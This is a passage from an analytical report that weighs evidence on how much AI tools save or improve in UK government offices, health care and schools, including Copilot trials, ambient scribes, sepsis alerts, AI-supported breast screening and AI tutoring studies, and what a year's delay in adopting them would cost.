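HMRC, the tax authority, used a stronger design. According to *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, published by Collab365 Spaces, HMRC allocated 3,000 licences at random across different roles, then adjusted the savings that staff reported for uneven use and for bias in the survey responses. The adjusted saving was 2–3% of the working week, or about 60 minutes for someone working full time, which is again 12 minutes a day. Random allocation deals with the main weakness of trials with volunteers, who may be more enthusiastic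 than their colleagues or do work that suits the tool better. But HMRC still relied on staff to estimate their own time savings, and random allocation does not make those estimates more accurate.

The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, avoided that problem in *AI and the future of work* by timing people directly. It recruited 500 people online, gave them short work tasks and let a random group use a leading language model released in early 2025. An AI system graded the work, and human graders checked a sample. People with the model scored 25% higher on average, but the institute found no statistically significant difference in how long the two groups took.

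The second result is consistent with AI having saved time. The group with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute, which implies that it took roughly 22% less time, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

The effects also varied widely across the four tasks. AI cut the time people took to interpret information for others by 42% but did not improve quality. In monitoring a process and drafting a technical specification, it raised quality by 22–23% but had no clear effect on time. In planning and prioritising work, it made no significant difference to either. Measuring only time saved would have missed the quality gains in monitoring and specification. However, the tasks needed no specialist knowledge, and participants did not have to deal with a department's old files and computer systems.

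Australian trials tested even older versions of Copilot. The Australian Government's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* came out in October 2024, when the British trial had barely begun. At Australia's Treasury, 218 people took part in a 14-week trial in mid-2024 and found Copilot less useful than they had expected, according to Office Watch. British users later became keener with experience. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 50% remembered being extremely interested in getting a licence at first, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping it.

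| Trial | Who received Copilot | How the saving was estimated | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 staff in 12 organisations | Users' own estimates | 26 minutes |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 staff, about 70% volunteers | One-week diaries, corrected for unused output and extra tasks | About 25 minutes, calculated from task averages |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 volunteers and nominees | Time spent on tasks, compared with non-users | 10 to 19 minutes, possibly per task |
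| NHS England | More than 30,000 staff | Reportedly 86 case studies | 43 minutes, or 12 from the total hours |
| HMRC, as reported by Collab365 Spaces | 3,000 staff chosen at random | Users' own estimates, adjusted for bias | 12 minutes |

For an official who works 7.4 hours a day, 12 minutes is just under 3% of working time and 26 minutes is just under 6%. The large national estimates, including the £45bn, depend on much bigger savings. Halving the time spent on a third of all public-sector work, for instance, would free 17% of working time. The trials covered mostly desk workers, whose jobs suit the tool better than those of nurses or teachers, so the gap between the savings in the trials and those behind the estimates is probably wider for the public sector as a whole.

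Better models should narrow it, though by how much is uncertain. In April 2026 HMRC was rolling out 29,000 Copilot licences and preparing to activate AI agents, which carry out several steps of a job themselves (Horton, 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*). The cross-government trial left agents out of its analysis because Microsoft introduced them partway through. An agent that completes a whole case would change the estimated savings far more than an assistant that drafts the covering letter, so the savings from 2024 are a poor guide to the cost of delaying agents.

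### What a saved minute is worth

A department has to deduct the time staff spend checking AI output before it counts the time saved as a benefit. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, users reported spending less time than usual on checking for half of the emails they wrote with Copilot, but more for 30% of the presentations. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions spent so long checking that search results were relevant that searching by hand would have been better.

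The remaining time is saved in small amounts, which are hard to turn into financial savings. If each person saves 12 minutes a day, it takes 37 people to free the equivalent of one full-time post. To cut spending, a manager would have to move work between those 37 people until one post had no work left, and then leave that post unfilled. This is feasible in a large office where everyone processes the same form, but much harder in a policy team of eight specialists.

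Most of the saved time went into more work. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of the users who saved time said they used it for other tasks, and around 60% said they used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. They mentioned projects that were important but never urgent. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used the time for training or a lunchtime walk.

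Offices unsurprisingly absorb the time saved. In a survey for the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025), 66% of public organisations gave a lack of resources as a common reason for not finishing administrative work on time, and 56% gave unplanned requests. An office with a backlog can use all the time it saves to catch up, without reducing its budget. Clearing the backlog has value, but how much depends on the work in it.

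These uncertainties make a large difference to the cost of delay. In an invented department, 10,000 staff each cost £30 an hour and work 220 days a year, and licences, training and support cost £300 a person. If Copilot saves 12 minutes a day, averaged over everyone with a licence, the time is worth £13.2m a year. At a realisation rate of 25%, the benefit is £3.3m, which leaves £0.3m after costs. If the saving is 26 minutes and the realisation rate is 50%, the net benefit is £11.3m. A year's delay therefore costs this department between £0.3m and £11.3m, and the evidence from existing trials is not enough to narrow that range.

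A cheap tool can recover its cost even at a low realisation rate. The NHS deal costs about £240 a person, which is equivalent to less than ten hours of work at £25 an hour. A user who saves four hours a month would cover this in under three months if all of that time were realised, and in about two years if only a tenth were. Training and support would add to the cost, and the Government Digital Service found that getting staff to use Copilot took substantial effort.

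### Larger caseloads and better work

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a briefing on how to judge claims about AI and public-sector productivity. The institute warned that a single estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions and can lock in technology for years, as Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. It found that most studies measure time or cost but do not examine whether services improve. Many also leave out the lifetime cost of the technology and what else the money could have bought. In *Measuring up*, an article about the briefing, Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, adds that researchers rarely follow up pilots, so there is little evidence on whether savings last.

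Parker's main example comes from the institute's research with social workers who used AI to transcribe their conversations. The social workers thought less paperwork could give them more time for families, but some managers implied that they might use the time to give each social worker more cases. According to Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice*, most of the social workers interviewed felt that so far they had decided how to use the time themselves, although one team leader expected that targets could change this.

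Suppose a social worker with 20 cases saves a tenth of the week. If the manager adds two cases, recorded output rises by 10%. If the social worker instead spends the time with the existing 20 families, a measure that counts only cases shows no gain, even though this use of the time may do more good. Parker points out that larger caseloads may also add to stress, drive people out of the profession and leave less time to make sure the work is safe, so that productivity eventually falls.

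National statistics have the same problem. Productivity is output divided by input, and a company's output can be valued at its price, but most public services are free or subsidised. If statisticians valued a service at what it cost, output would always equal input and productivity could never change. A department that used AI to do the same work with fewer staff would appear to have produced less. The Office for National Statistics therefore measures quantity, such as the number of knee operations, and quality, such as how patients fare afterwards. This works better for operations than for ministerial briefings, which have no obvious unit of quantity or quality. Much of what Copilot helps officials write is similarly hard to measure, so even a real improvement might never appear in the figures.

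In February 2024 the office tested a survey that asked public sector workers to record their activities over 24 hours in an online diary. The UK Statistics Authority's review mentions changes in the use of AI as a possible reason to repeat the survey. Comparing diaries from before and after an AI roll-out would show whether workers had moved from paperwork to other work, without asking them to guess how much time AI had saved them.

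Supporters can fairly argue that trials focused on minutes saved miss much of what staff value in the tools. In the cross-government trial, 82% of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot. At the Department for Work and Pensions, users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher than comparable colleagues did, on a seven-point scale. Staff with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or dyslexia described benefits that an average time saving does not show. One user with a hearing disability told the Department for Business and Trade that they could now relax a little in meetings without fear of missing something.

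Enthusiasm among volunteers does not fully explain these results. The Department for Business and Trade found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and staff given a licence at random, although only about 54 of the 300 diaries came from the second group. If satisfied staff stay longer, the department also saves money on recruitment and training, a cashable benefit that a count of minutes omits. But the trials lasted only three to six months and did not track resignations. The quality ratings also came from the users themselves, and the few slides and spreadsheets that an independent analyst marked were worse with Copilot than without it.

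## Health: what trials show and what a year is worth

The evidence on AI's benefits is better in health than in office work, because researchers have randomly assigned patients to care with or without AI and hospitals record their outcomes. Published estimates of how much AI could save whole health systems make little use of these trials and differ widely. As a share of health spending, one estimate for the United States is 20 to 40 times as high as one for the UK.

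### Two estimates of savings

Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* that wider adoption of AI could save 5–10% of American health spending, or $200bn to $360bn a year in 2019 dollars. They estimated the savings from specific uses in hospitals, doctors' practices and private insurers, such as scheduling operating theatres and processing claims, and scaled them up to the whole health system. They thought the savings could be achieved within five years with the technology of the time, and did not count generative AI. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, as a record of what analysts expected before hospitals began using large language models.

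The four authors, three of whom worked for the consultancy McKinsey, warned that many of their insights came from experience with organisations rather than from trials, and that their evidence was less rigorous than in most economics papers. In one of their examples, a hospital's operating theatres looked fully booked but were in use only about 60% of the time, and an AI scheduler freed more slots. A hospital with that much unused capacity has a lot to gain from better scheduling, so its results are a poor guide to what the average hospital would gain.

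Sarkar, Drovandi and Reddy (2026), in *Bayesian Analysis of AI-Driven Cost Savings in UK and Australian Health Care*, arrived at a much lower figure for the UK. They estimated savings of $949m a year, with a 95% interval of $721m to $1,174m. The central figure is about £750m, or 0.26% of health spending. They covered only radiology, workflow and the scheduling of staff, and assumed the limited adoption they thought plausible for 2024. For each area, they calculated:

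**Yearly saving = health spending × area's share of spending × adoption rate × effectiveness × (1 − risk of failure)**

The result is a gross saving. Sarkar and colleagues left out software licences, training and other implementation costs, as well as any effect on patients' health.

Staff scheduling contributes $592m of the $949m, so it is the best place to test the model. The authors used a Bayesian method, starting with a plausible range for each input and then adjusting the ranges to fit observations. The table shows the averages before and after the adjustment.

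| Input for UK staff scheduling | Starting assumption | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay | $111bn | $111bn |
| Adoption rate | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Effectiveness | 30.1% | 26.8% |
| Chance of success | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Yearly saving | $2.3bn | $0.6bn |

The starting assumptions imply a saving almost four times the final estimate of $592m. The estimate fell so far because the model also had to match a single figure for the saving, which Sarkar and colleagues had constructed from published studies. They gave the expected error in this figure as $87.2m, or 15% of its value, so the figure must have been about $581m, which is within 2% of the final estimate.

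Sarkar and colleagues tied effectiveness and the risk of failure to separate observations, so neither could change much. Adoption had no such observation, so it absorbed most of the adjustment. They interpret the low adoption rate as a sign of strong organisational barriers, but adoption would have fallen in the same way if any other input had been too high. One probably was, because they define effectiveness as the reduction in overtime and excess scheduling costs but apply it to the entire pay bill. If those costs were 5% of pay, the starting assumptions would give a saving of about $120m, and adoption would have had to rise to match the $581m.

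The 95% interval therefore shows how closely the model reproduces the figure it was given, not how accurately anyone knows what AI would save. The paper acknowledges that the model is "formally underidentified", meaning that many combinations of inputs fit the data equally well. Its scenarios, which range from $357m to $1,845m, give a better idea of the uncertainty, though they start from the same constructed figures.

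The failure rate used for staff scheduling also has a weak connection to scheduling. It combines two reviews of medical AI, in which 18 of 39 trials and 6 of 14 real-world deployments had failed to show a worthwhile benefit to patients, and a rota system can fail for quite different reasons. The rate for UK radiology comes from an NHS chest-imaging programme in which 23 of 66 hospital trusts had not yet put the tools into clinical use.

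Sarkar and colleagues advise readers to treat the staff savings mainly as freed capacity rather than cash. They project total UK savings of $10.1bn for 2024–2030, which includes inflation of 4% a year.

### What doctors do with time saved on notes

AI note-taking tools, also called ambient scribes, record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Researchers have measured their effect more reliably than Copilot's in government offices, because hospital record systems log how long doctors spend writing.

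Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or neither. Over two months from November 2024, Nabla cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to doctors without a tool. DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. These percentages are averages over all visits, though doctors used the tools in only about 30% of them. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant errors in the notes.

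In a smaller Wisconsin trial, 66 clinicians received a scribe at different, randomly chosen times. Burnout fell by 20% and time spent on notes fell by an average of 21 minutes, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). The overall evidence on time is weak. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that combined the available studies, found a small average reduction in documentation time, but the margin of error includes a substantial increase.

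How doctors used the saved time matters more for the cost of delay. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a 2026 study of five American hospitals that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Scribe users spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation, or 80 minutes over a five-day week, and saw half a patient more a week. If a visit takes 25 minutes, about 16% of the saved time went into extra visits, a low realisation rate. Scribe users did not spend significantly less time on records outside working hours, so the study does not account for most of the saved time. It may have gone into better care, such as longer conversations with patients.

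The extra visits brought in $167 a month per clinician. In a tax-funded service, the benefit would be the visits themselves, about 22 a year for a clinician who works 44 weeks. If 10,000 clinicians got their scribes a year late, patients would lose about 220,000 appointments. The loss would also include whatever lower burnout is worth. However, the study did not randomly assign clinicians, so those who adopted a scribe may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

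### The sepsis alert and the 17%

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment improves the chance of survival, so an earlier warning could save lives. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied an AI model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER predicts sepsis from electronic health records and alerts a nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. The researchers estimated that it reduced hospital deaths among sepsis patients by 17%.

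This before-and-after study compared 5,065 patients from the two years before the alert with 1,152 from the five months after it. Mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after, a relative fall of 8%. The 17% figure is the difference between 9.5% and the 11.4% mortality that a statistical forecast predicted without the alert. More than half of the estimated effect therefore comes from a predicted rise in mortality, from 10.3% to 11.4%, that did not happen.

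The alert saved an estimated 22 lives in five months using the forecast, or about nine using the unadjusted rates. The forecast may be right, since the alert ran from December to April, when hospitals are under more strain, and the model accounted for the season and how ill patients were. But patients in the later period were about as ill on arrival as those in the earlier one, which gives no obvious reason to expect a rise in deaths.

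Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison department without the alert during the same months. Boussina and colleagues also did not examine the alert's effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

Randomised trials have mostly shown faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of 598 patients in which an alert cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (24.1 compared with 22.5). In a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. Only the non-randomised sepsis studies in the review reported an effect on deaths.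 Boussina and colleagues cite a randomised trial that found lower mortality, but it had only 142 patients.

Hospitals can also use alerts that need no AI. *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports a randomised trial of an electronic alert, based on a simple clinical score, at five Saudi hospitals. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days with the alert than without it. If a hospital could install a simple alert like this while it waits for an AI version, the only lives lost to the delay would be the additional ones that AI would have saved.

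The financial evidence has the same weakness as the San Diego study. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* reports that the average cost of an admission fell from €26,517 to €24,630 after a hospital introduced an AI model. But it compares 2011–2019 with 2019–2024, and hospitals changed many other things about sepsis care in those years.

### Breast screening and the difference between detection and survival

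The strongest trial of AI in health care is in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening.

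| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman, with no significant increase in false alarms. Using AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

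*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next round, often because the woman has noticed symptoms. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its aim of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The women in the AI group did have fewer large or invasive ones.

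The two sets of results show why detection is a poor measure of benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Women were assigned at random to groups of almost equal size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. But doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting those found at screening and those found before the next round. Apart from any difference due to chance, the extra 65 are tumours that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never.

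Finding a tumour at an earlier screening helps if treatment works better at that stage. But screening can also find tumours that would never have caused symptoms, which is called overdiagnosis and exposes women to surgery and worry for no benefit. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these never do. About half the increase in in situ cancers was high-grade disease, which is more likely to become dangerous.

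Survival after diagnosis can also mislead. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 70 whatever doctors do. If they diagnose her at 66, she survives for four years. If AI brings the diagnosis forward to 63, she survives for seven, but she still dies at 70. To avoid this error, researchers must compare how many women in each trial group die of breast cancer over many years.

A trial that measured deaths would have to be very large. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, an American modelling study, estimates that AI would prevent 0.13 deaths for every 1,000 women who have a scan every two years from age 40 to 74, or one death for about every 7,700 women over 35 years of screening. Direct evidence on deaths would take decades to collect, so a government has to decide using earlier outcomes and a model of how they affect deaths.

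### What a year of AI-supported screening is worth

Health economists convert a clinical effect into money in four steps:

**Yearly value = eligible patients × change in outcome per patient × QALYs per outcome × value of a QALY**

This example assumes that a hypothetical programme screens a million women a year and has the same effects as MASAI. It also makes two assumptions that don't come from the trial: that catching a cancer at screening instead of later lowers the chance of dying from it by 10 percentage points, and that preventing a death yields 15 QALYs. Each cancer caught earlier is then worth 1.5 QALYs.

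The value placed on a QALY depends on what the figure is used for. NICE compares a new treatment's cost per QALY with a threshold. *AI Interventions in Cancer Screening* (Roadevin and Hill, 2025) explains that this threshold represents an opportunity cost, because the NHS's money for anything new has to come from other patients' care. The calculation below uses £20,000 per QALY.

| Outcome counted | Change per million women | QALYs | Yearly value |
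|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers found at screening | 1,400 | 2,100 | £42m |
| Interval cancers avoided, central estimate | 210 | 315 | £6m |
| Interval cancers avoided, best case in the 95% interval | 620 | 930 | £19m |
| Interval cancers avoided, worst case in the 95% interval | −320 | −480 | −£10m |

The same trial gives a value of £42m or £6m, depending on which outcome is used. The £42m is too high because it treats every extra detection as a cancer that would otherwise have been caught too late. The £6m may be too low because it leaves out the benefit of AI finding some tumours one screening round earlier. The value placed on a QALY also varies, and analysts who base it on what people would pay for better health may use a much higher figure. At £70,000 per QALY, the £6m becomes £22m.

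The radiologists' time that AI saves is worth little money. *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, by the consultancy Adelphi Values PROVE, assumes that a human reading costs £4.83 and an AI reading £4.72. MASAI's AI group needed 0.92 fewer human readings per woman, worth about £4.4m for a million women. The software would cost £4.7m, slightly more than the saving. If the software were half the price, the programme would save £2m a year.

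However, pay understates the value of radiologists if the service cannot recruit them. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* notes that a worldwide shortage of breast radiologists makes it hard to keep using two readers. If a programme would have to postpone screening without AI, the counterfactual is worse than standard care and a delay costs more.

Published models disagree about whether AI screening is worth buying. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled British women from their first screening invitation at 50. If AI replaced both human readers, the benefit would be worth £26.29m for the 163,016 women first invited in 2024. Of this, £26.01m is lower spending and £0.28m is better health, which amounts to 14 QALYs, or about 45 minutes of full health per woman. Adding AI to two human readers would produce the largest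 health gain, but would cost too much to justify.

The saving is about £160 per woman. At Adelphi's prices, two human readings at each of seven screenings cost only £68, so more than half of the saving must come from something else, such as less follow-up or a higher assumed cost of reading. MASAI also did not test AI without a radiologist.

In the American model, AI adds 3.09 QALYs per 1,000 women over a lifetime at a cost of $303,279 per QALY, and it was not cost-effective in 98% of simulations. The extra cost is about $52 per scan, roughly ten times Adelphi's price for an AI reading. The health gain is much larger in the American model than in the British one, but AI looks like a bad purchase in the American model because it costs so much more.

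For the invented programme, a one-year delay loses health worth about £6m if the software has a fixed end date. If the delay instead postpones ten years of use and the analyst discounts health at 1.5%, the loss is about £0.9m.

Sepsis alerts prevent deaths soon after doctors start using them, so their yearly value can be large even for a few hospitals. At the rate in the San Diego study, the two departments would save 55 lives a year. If each survivor gained five QALYs, the benefit would be worth £5.5m a year at £20,000 per QALY, or £2.3m using the unadjusted fall in mortality. The five-QALY assumption is deliberately low because many sepsis patients are old or have other illnesses.

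### Longer queues after faster detection

These calculations assume that every patient with a suspicious result gets prompt tests and treatment. If a service has no spare capacity, finding more suspected cancers makes other patients wait. Suppose a clinic can do 100 biopsies a week and receives 98 referrals. If a new tool raises referrals to 103, the queue grows by three a week. After a year, 156 patients are waiting, and each new patient waits about a week and a half longer than before.

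Something similar may have happened in England during a trial of the Galleri blood test, which uses machine learning to look for signs of many cancers in fragments of DNA. More than 142,000 volunteers took part. According to the NHS-Galleri trial website, yearly testing led to fewer diagnoses of the most advanced cancers but no reduction in late-stage cancers overall.

*Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (Mann and colleagues, 2026) examined how the trial affected waiting times for everyone. It compared the eight regions that took part with the 13 that did not, using 1.9 million referrals for suspected head and neck, lung, and upper digestive cancers. The NHS aims to confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. In the first six months, the share of patients who waited longer rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the trial regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3%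 elsewhere. After adjustment, the share in the trial regions was 3.4 percentage points higher than expected. The gap widened to 4.8 points in the next six months and was no longer statistically significant after that.

Referrals also rose more in the trial regions at first, which is consistent with the test adding to the queue. But the regions were not chosen at random, and hospitals were still recovering from the pandemic at different speeds. Mann and colleagues describe the increase in delays as modest, and they did not measure whether it harmed patients.

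Sumant Ranji, a doctor who directs a centre for diagnostic research, applies the finding to AI in *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*. Ranji argues that the supply of CT scanners, specialists and biopsies is fixed, so patients flagged by AI join the same queue as everyone else. More than 90% of people whom British doctors refer for suspected cancer don't have it, so a tool that made doctors slightly more cautious could add many healthy people to the queue. Ranji acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI-assisted diagnosis leads to more tests.

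AI could also shorten queues. In MASAI, recalls were higher with AI by about 1.5 per 1,000 women, a difference that may be due to chance, but AI freed almost half of the reading time. AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, who led the analysis of interval cancers, as saying that radiologists could use this time for other work, which "might shorten the waiting times for patients". This could help patients waiting for a scan to be read, but not those held up by a shortage of surgeons or pathologists.

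Treatment is already a bottleneck in England. Roadevin and Hill report that only 65.9% of cancer patients started treatment within 62 days of an urgent referral in the first half of 2024, against a target of 85%. Women who have had breast cancer are scanned every year instead of every three years, so each extra diagnosis adds to later demand for screening. An estimate of the cost of delay should deduct the harm from the longer waits that extra diagnoses would cause. If a hospital spends the year of delay adding biopsy and treatment capacity, the AI system will do more good when it arrives.

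Roadevin and Hill would like the NHS to spend more on women who do not attend screening. Attendance fell from 74.9% in 2018 to 66.4% in 2023, and non-attenders have the worst cancer outcomes. Restoring the earlier rate would bring in 85,000 more women for every million invited, and screening them would find about 425 cancers at MASAI's standard detection rate. Using AI to read the scans of the women who already attend would find about 930 extra cancers, but finding a cancer in a woman who would otherwise have had no screening would probably gain more QALYs. The NHS can do both unless they compete for the same money and staff, in which case the missed chance to raise attendance is part of the opportunity cost of AI.

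## Education: learning gains, learning losses and their value

A child normally goes through each school year once, and much of what a school teaches depends on what pupils learned the year before. A pupil who doesn't master fractions will struggle with algebra, and catching up takes extra teaching. Pupils in their last year may never get that teaching. Since people can work for 45 years after leaving school, even a small loss of learning can add up to a lot of lost pay. Delaying an AI tool that works therefore looks very expensive, but trial results range from large learning gains to losses.

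Researchers usually report learning gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and 0.3 SD moves them to the 62nd.

Published averages of these gains are unreliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 reported positive effects, and the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. A November 2026 Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues accepted only 52 studies as strong causal evidence. Many of the 52 took place in universities, and as a group they do not yet show whether learning gains last.

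### Larger gains in lessons led by teachers

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested AI tutoring in Nigeria. Secondary school students used Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, in after-school English sessions guided by teachers. After six weeks, they scored 0.31 SD higher than a comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English, the main outcome, was 0.23 SD. Some of this gain may have come from the extra hours with a teacher.

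BusinessDay reported that the gains equalled 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. If this refers to the 0.31 SD gain, it implies that a normal school year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD. The same gain would equal fewer years of schooling in a country where pupils learn more each year.

An eight-week trial in Sierra Leone in 2026 involved 1,423 pupils aged roughly 12 to 14. Teachers used the Guided Learning mode of Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons, with pupils working in pairs towards goals the teacher had set. Walker and colleagues report that maths scores rose by 0.258 SD and that stronger pupils gained more. Because the trial changed existing lessons instead of adding new ones, it is better evidence of AI's own effect than the Nigerian trial. But Google helped to run it, and the pair work and class discussions may also have contributed to the gain.

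### Smaller gains where pupils rarely use the tutor

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly chose year groups to use Khan Academy, a maths practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily sessions for pupils who had fallen behind. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, which included other practice software. Scores rose by about 0.06 SD per school year. In the second year, the estimated gain for pupils who took part all year was 0.14 SD.

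Khanmigo itself may have contributed little to the gains. Earlier, non-randomised estimates for Khan Academy without AI imply similar gains per hour of practice. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, while some of the others were requests for jokes.

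Use was lower still in a trial of an AI literacy tutor in two other American districts. Pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Robinson, one of the researchers, says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that the result doesn't necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, because pupils never got close to the practice needed to find out. If learning rises in proportion to minutes of use, an estimate of learning gains that assumed full use would have been 12 to 30 times too high.

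Better models will not help pupils who never open the chat window. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice. This could increase use, but the change reached schools after the Tennessee trial ended.

### AI that assists a human tutor

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave the AI to tutors instead of pupils. They randomly assigned 783 tutors to work with or without the system for seven weeks. The tutors taught maths by text chat to 1,013 American pupils. Tutors with the system could press a button to see suggested replies to a pupil's mistake, and did so about once per session.

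Pupils whose tutors had access to the AI system were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson. The gain was 9 points for pupils with lower-rated tutors. Pupils switched between tutors with and without the system, so Wang and colleagues could not measure its effect on year-end scores. Their rough estimate for a full year is 0.024 SD, far less than the percentage-point gains might suggest.

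*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a smaller trial in five British secondary schools. Google's LearnLM model drafted messages to pupils, and expert tutors checked each one before sending it. The 165 pupils did at least as well in these sessions as with human tutors alone. Because tutors checked every message, the trial is weak evidence for unsupervised AI tutoring.

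England's government plans to provide AI tutoring for disadvantaged pupils. Tutors asked the government to consult them first because they feared the tools would lack human oversight (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). If the programme leaves out human checking, it will be cheaper than the British trial but may not produce the same result. A study announced in December 2026 found that AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*). The researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking" (Tes, 2026, *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths*).

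### How a chatbot can lower exam scores

Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students, who practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. One group used a standard GPT-4 chatbot. Another used a tutor version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and did not reveal the answer. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to students who practised without AI:

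| Group | Practice problems solved correctly | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| Tutor version | 127% more | No difference |

The standard chatbot left students worse off, so delaying it would have benefited them. The tutor version avoided this harm but produced no exam gain, so delaying it would not have lowered exam results. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would still have considered both a great success.

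However, unrestricted access does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students randomly allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Neither group used AI during the tests.

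The results may differ from those in Turkey because of how these students used AI. In their chat logs, most asked it to explain things. Those who had it write the essay submitted better essays that day, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than those of students without AI. This comparison is weak because only about 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, had it write the essay, and they chose to use it that way.

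Withholding the answer does not reliably protect learning either. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 American college students. Those whose chatbot immediately gave the answer and an explanation later scored higher than those whose chatbot started with encouragement and hints. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports a similar split between two other tools. One may have helped struggling middle-school pupils to practise maths, while the other made college students less engaged and lowered their grades.

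The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, plans to run three studies in spring and summer 2027 on pupils' use of AI. One will compare guided AI, standard AI and no AI in science revision, and pupils will take a test without AI one to two weeks later. This would directly test how the AI's design affects English pupils' learning.

Pupils will still use AI while their schools wait for the results. The EEF cites a survey in which two-thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds used AI to support their literacy and learning. Without a guided tool from school, many pupils would therefore use an ordinary chatbot at home. If the guided tool replaced harmful use of that chatbot, the cost of delay would be higher than a comparison with pupils without AI suggests. But the tool would not prevent the harm if pupils kept using the chatbot for homework anyway.

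### Time saved on lesson planning

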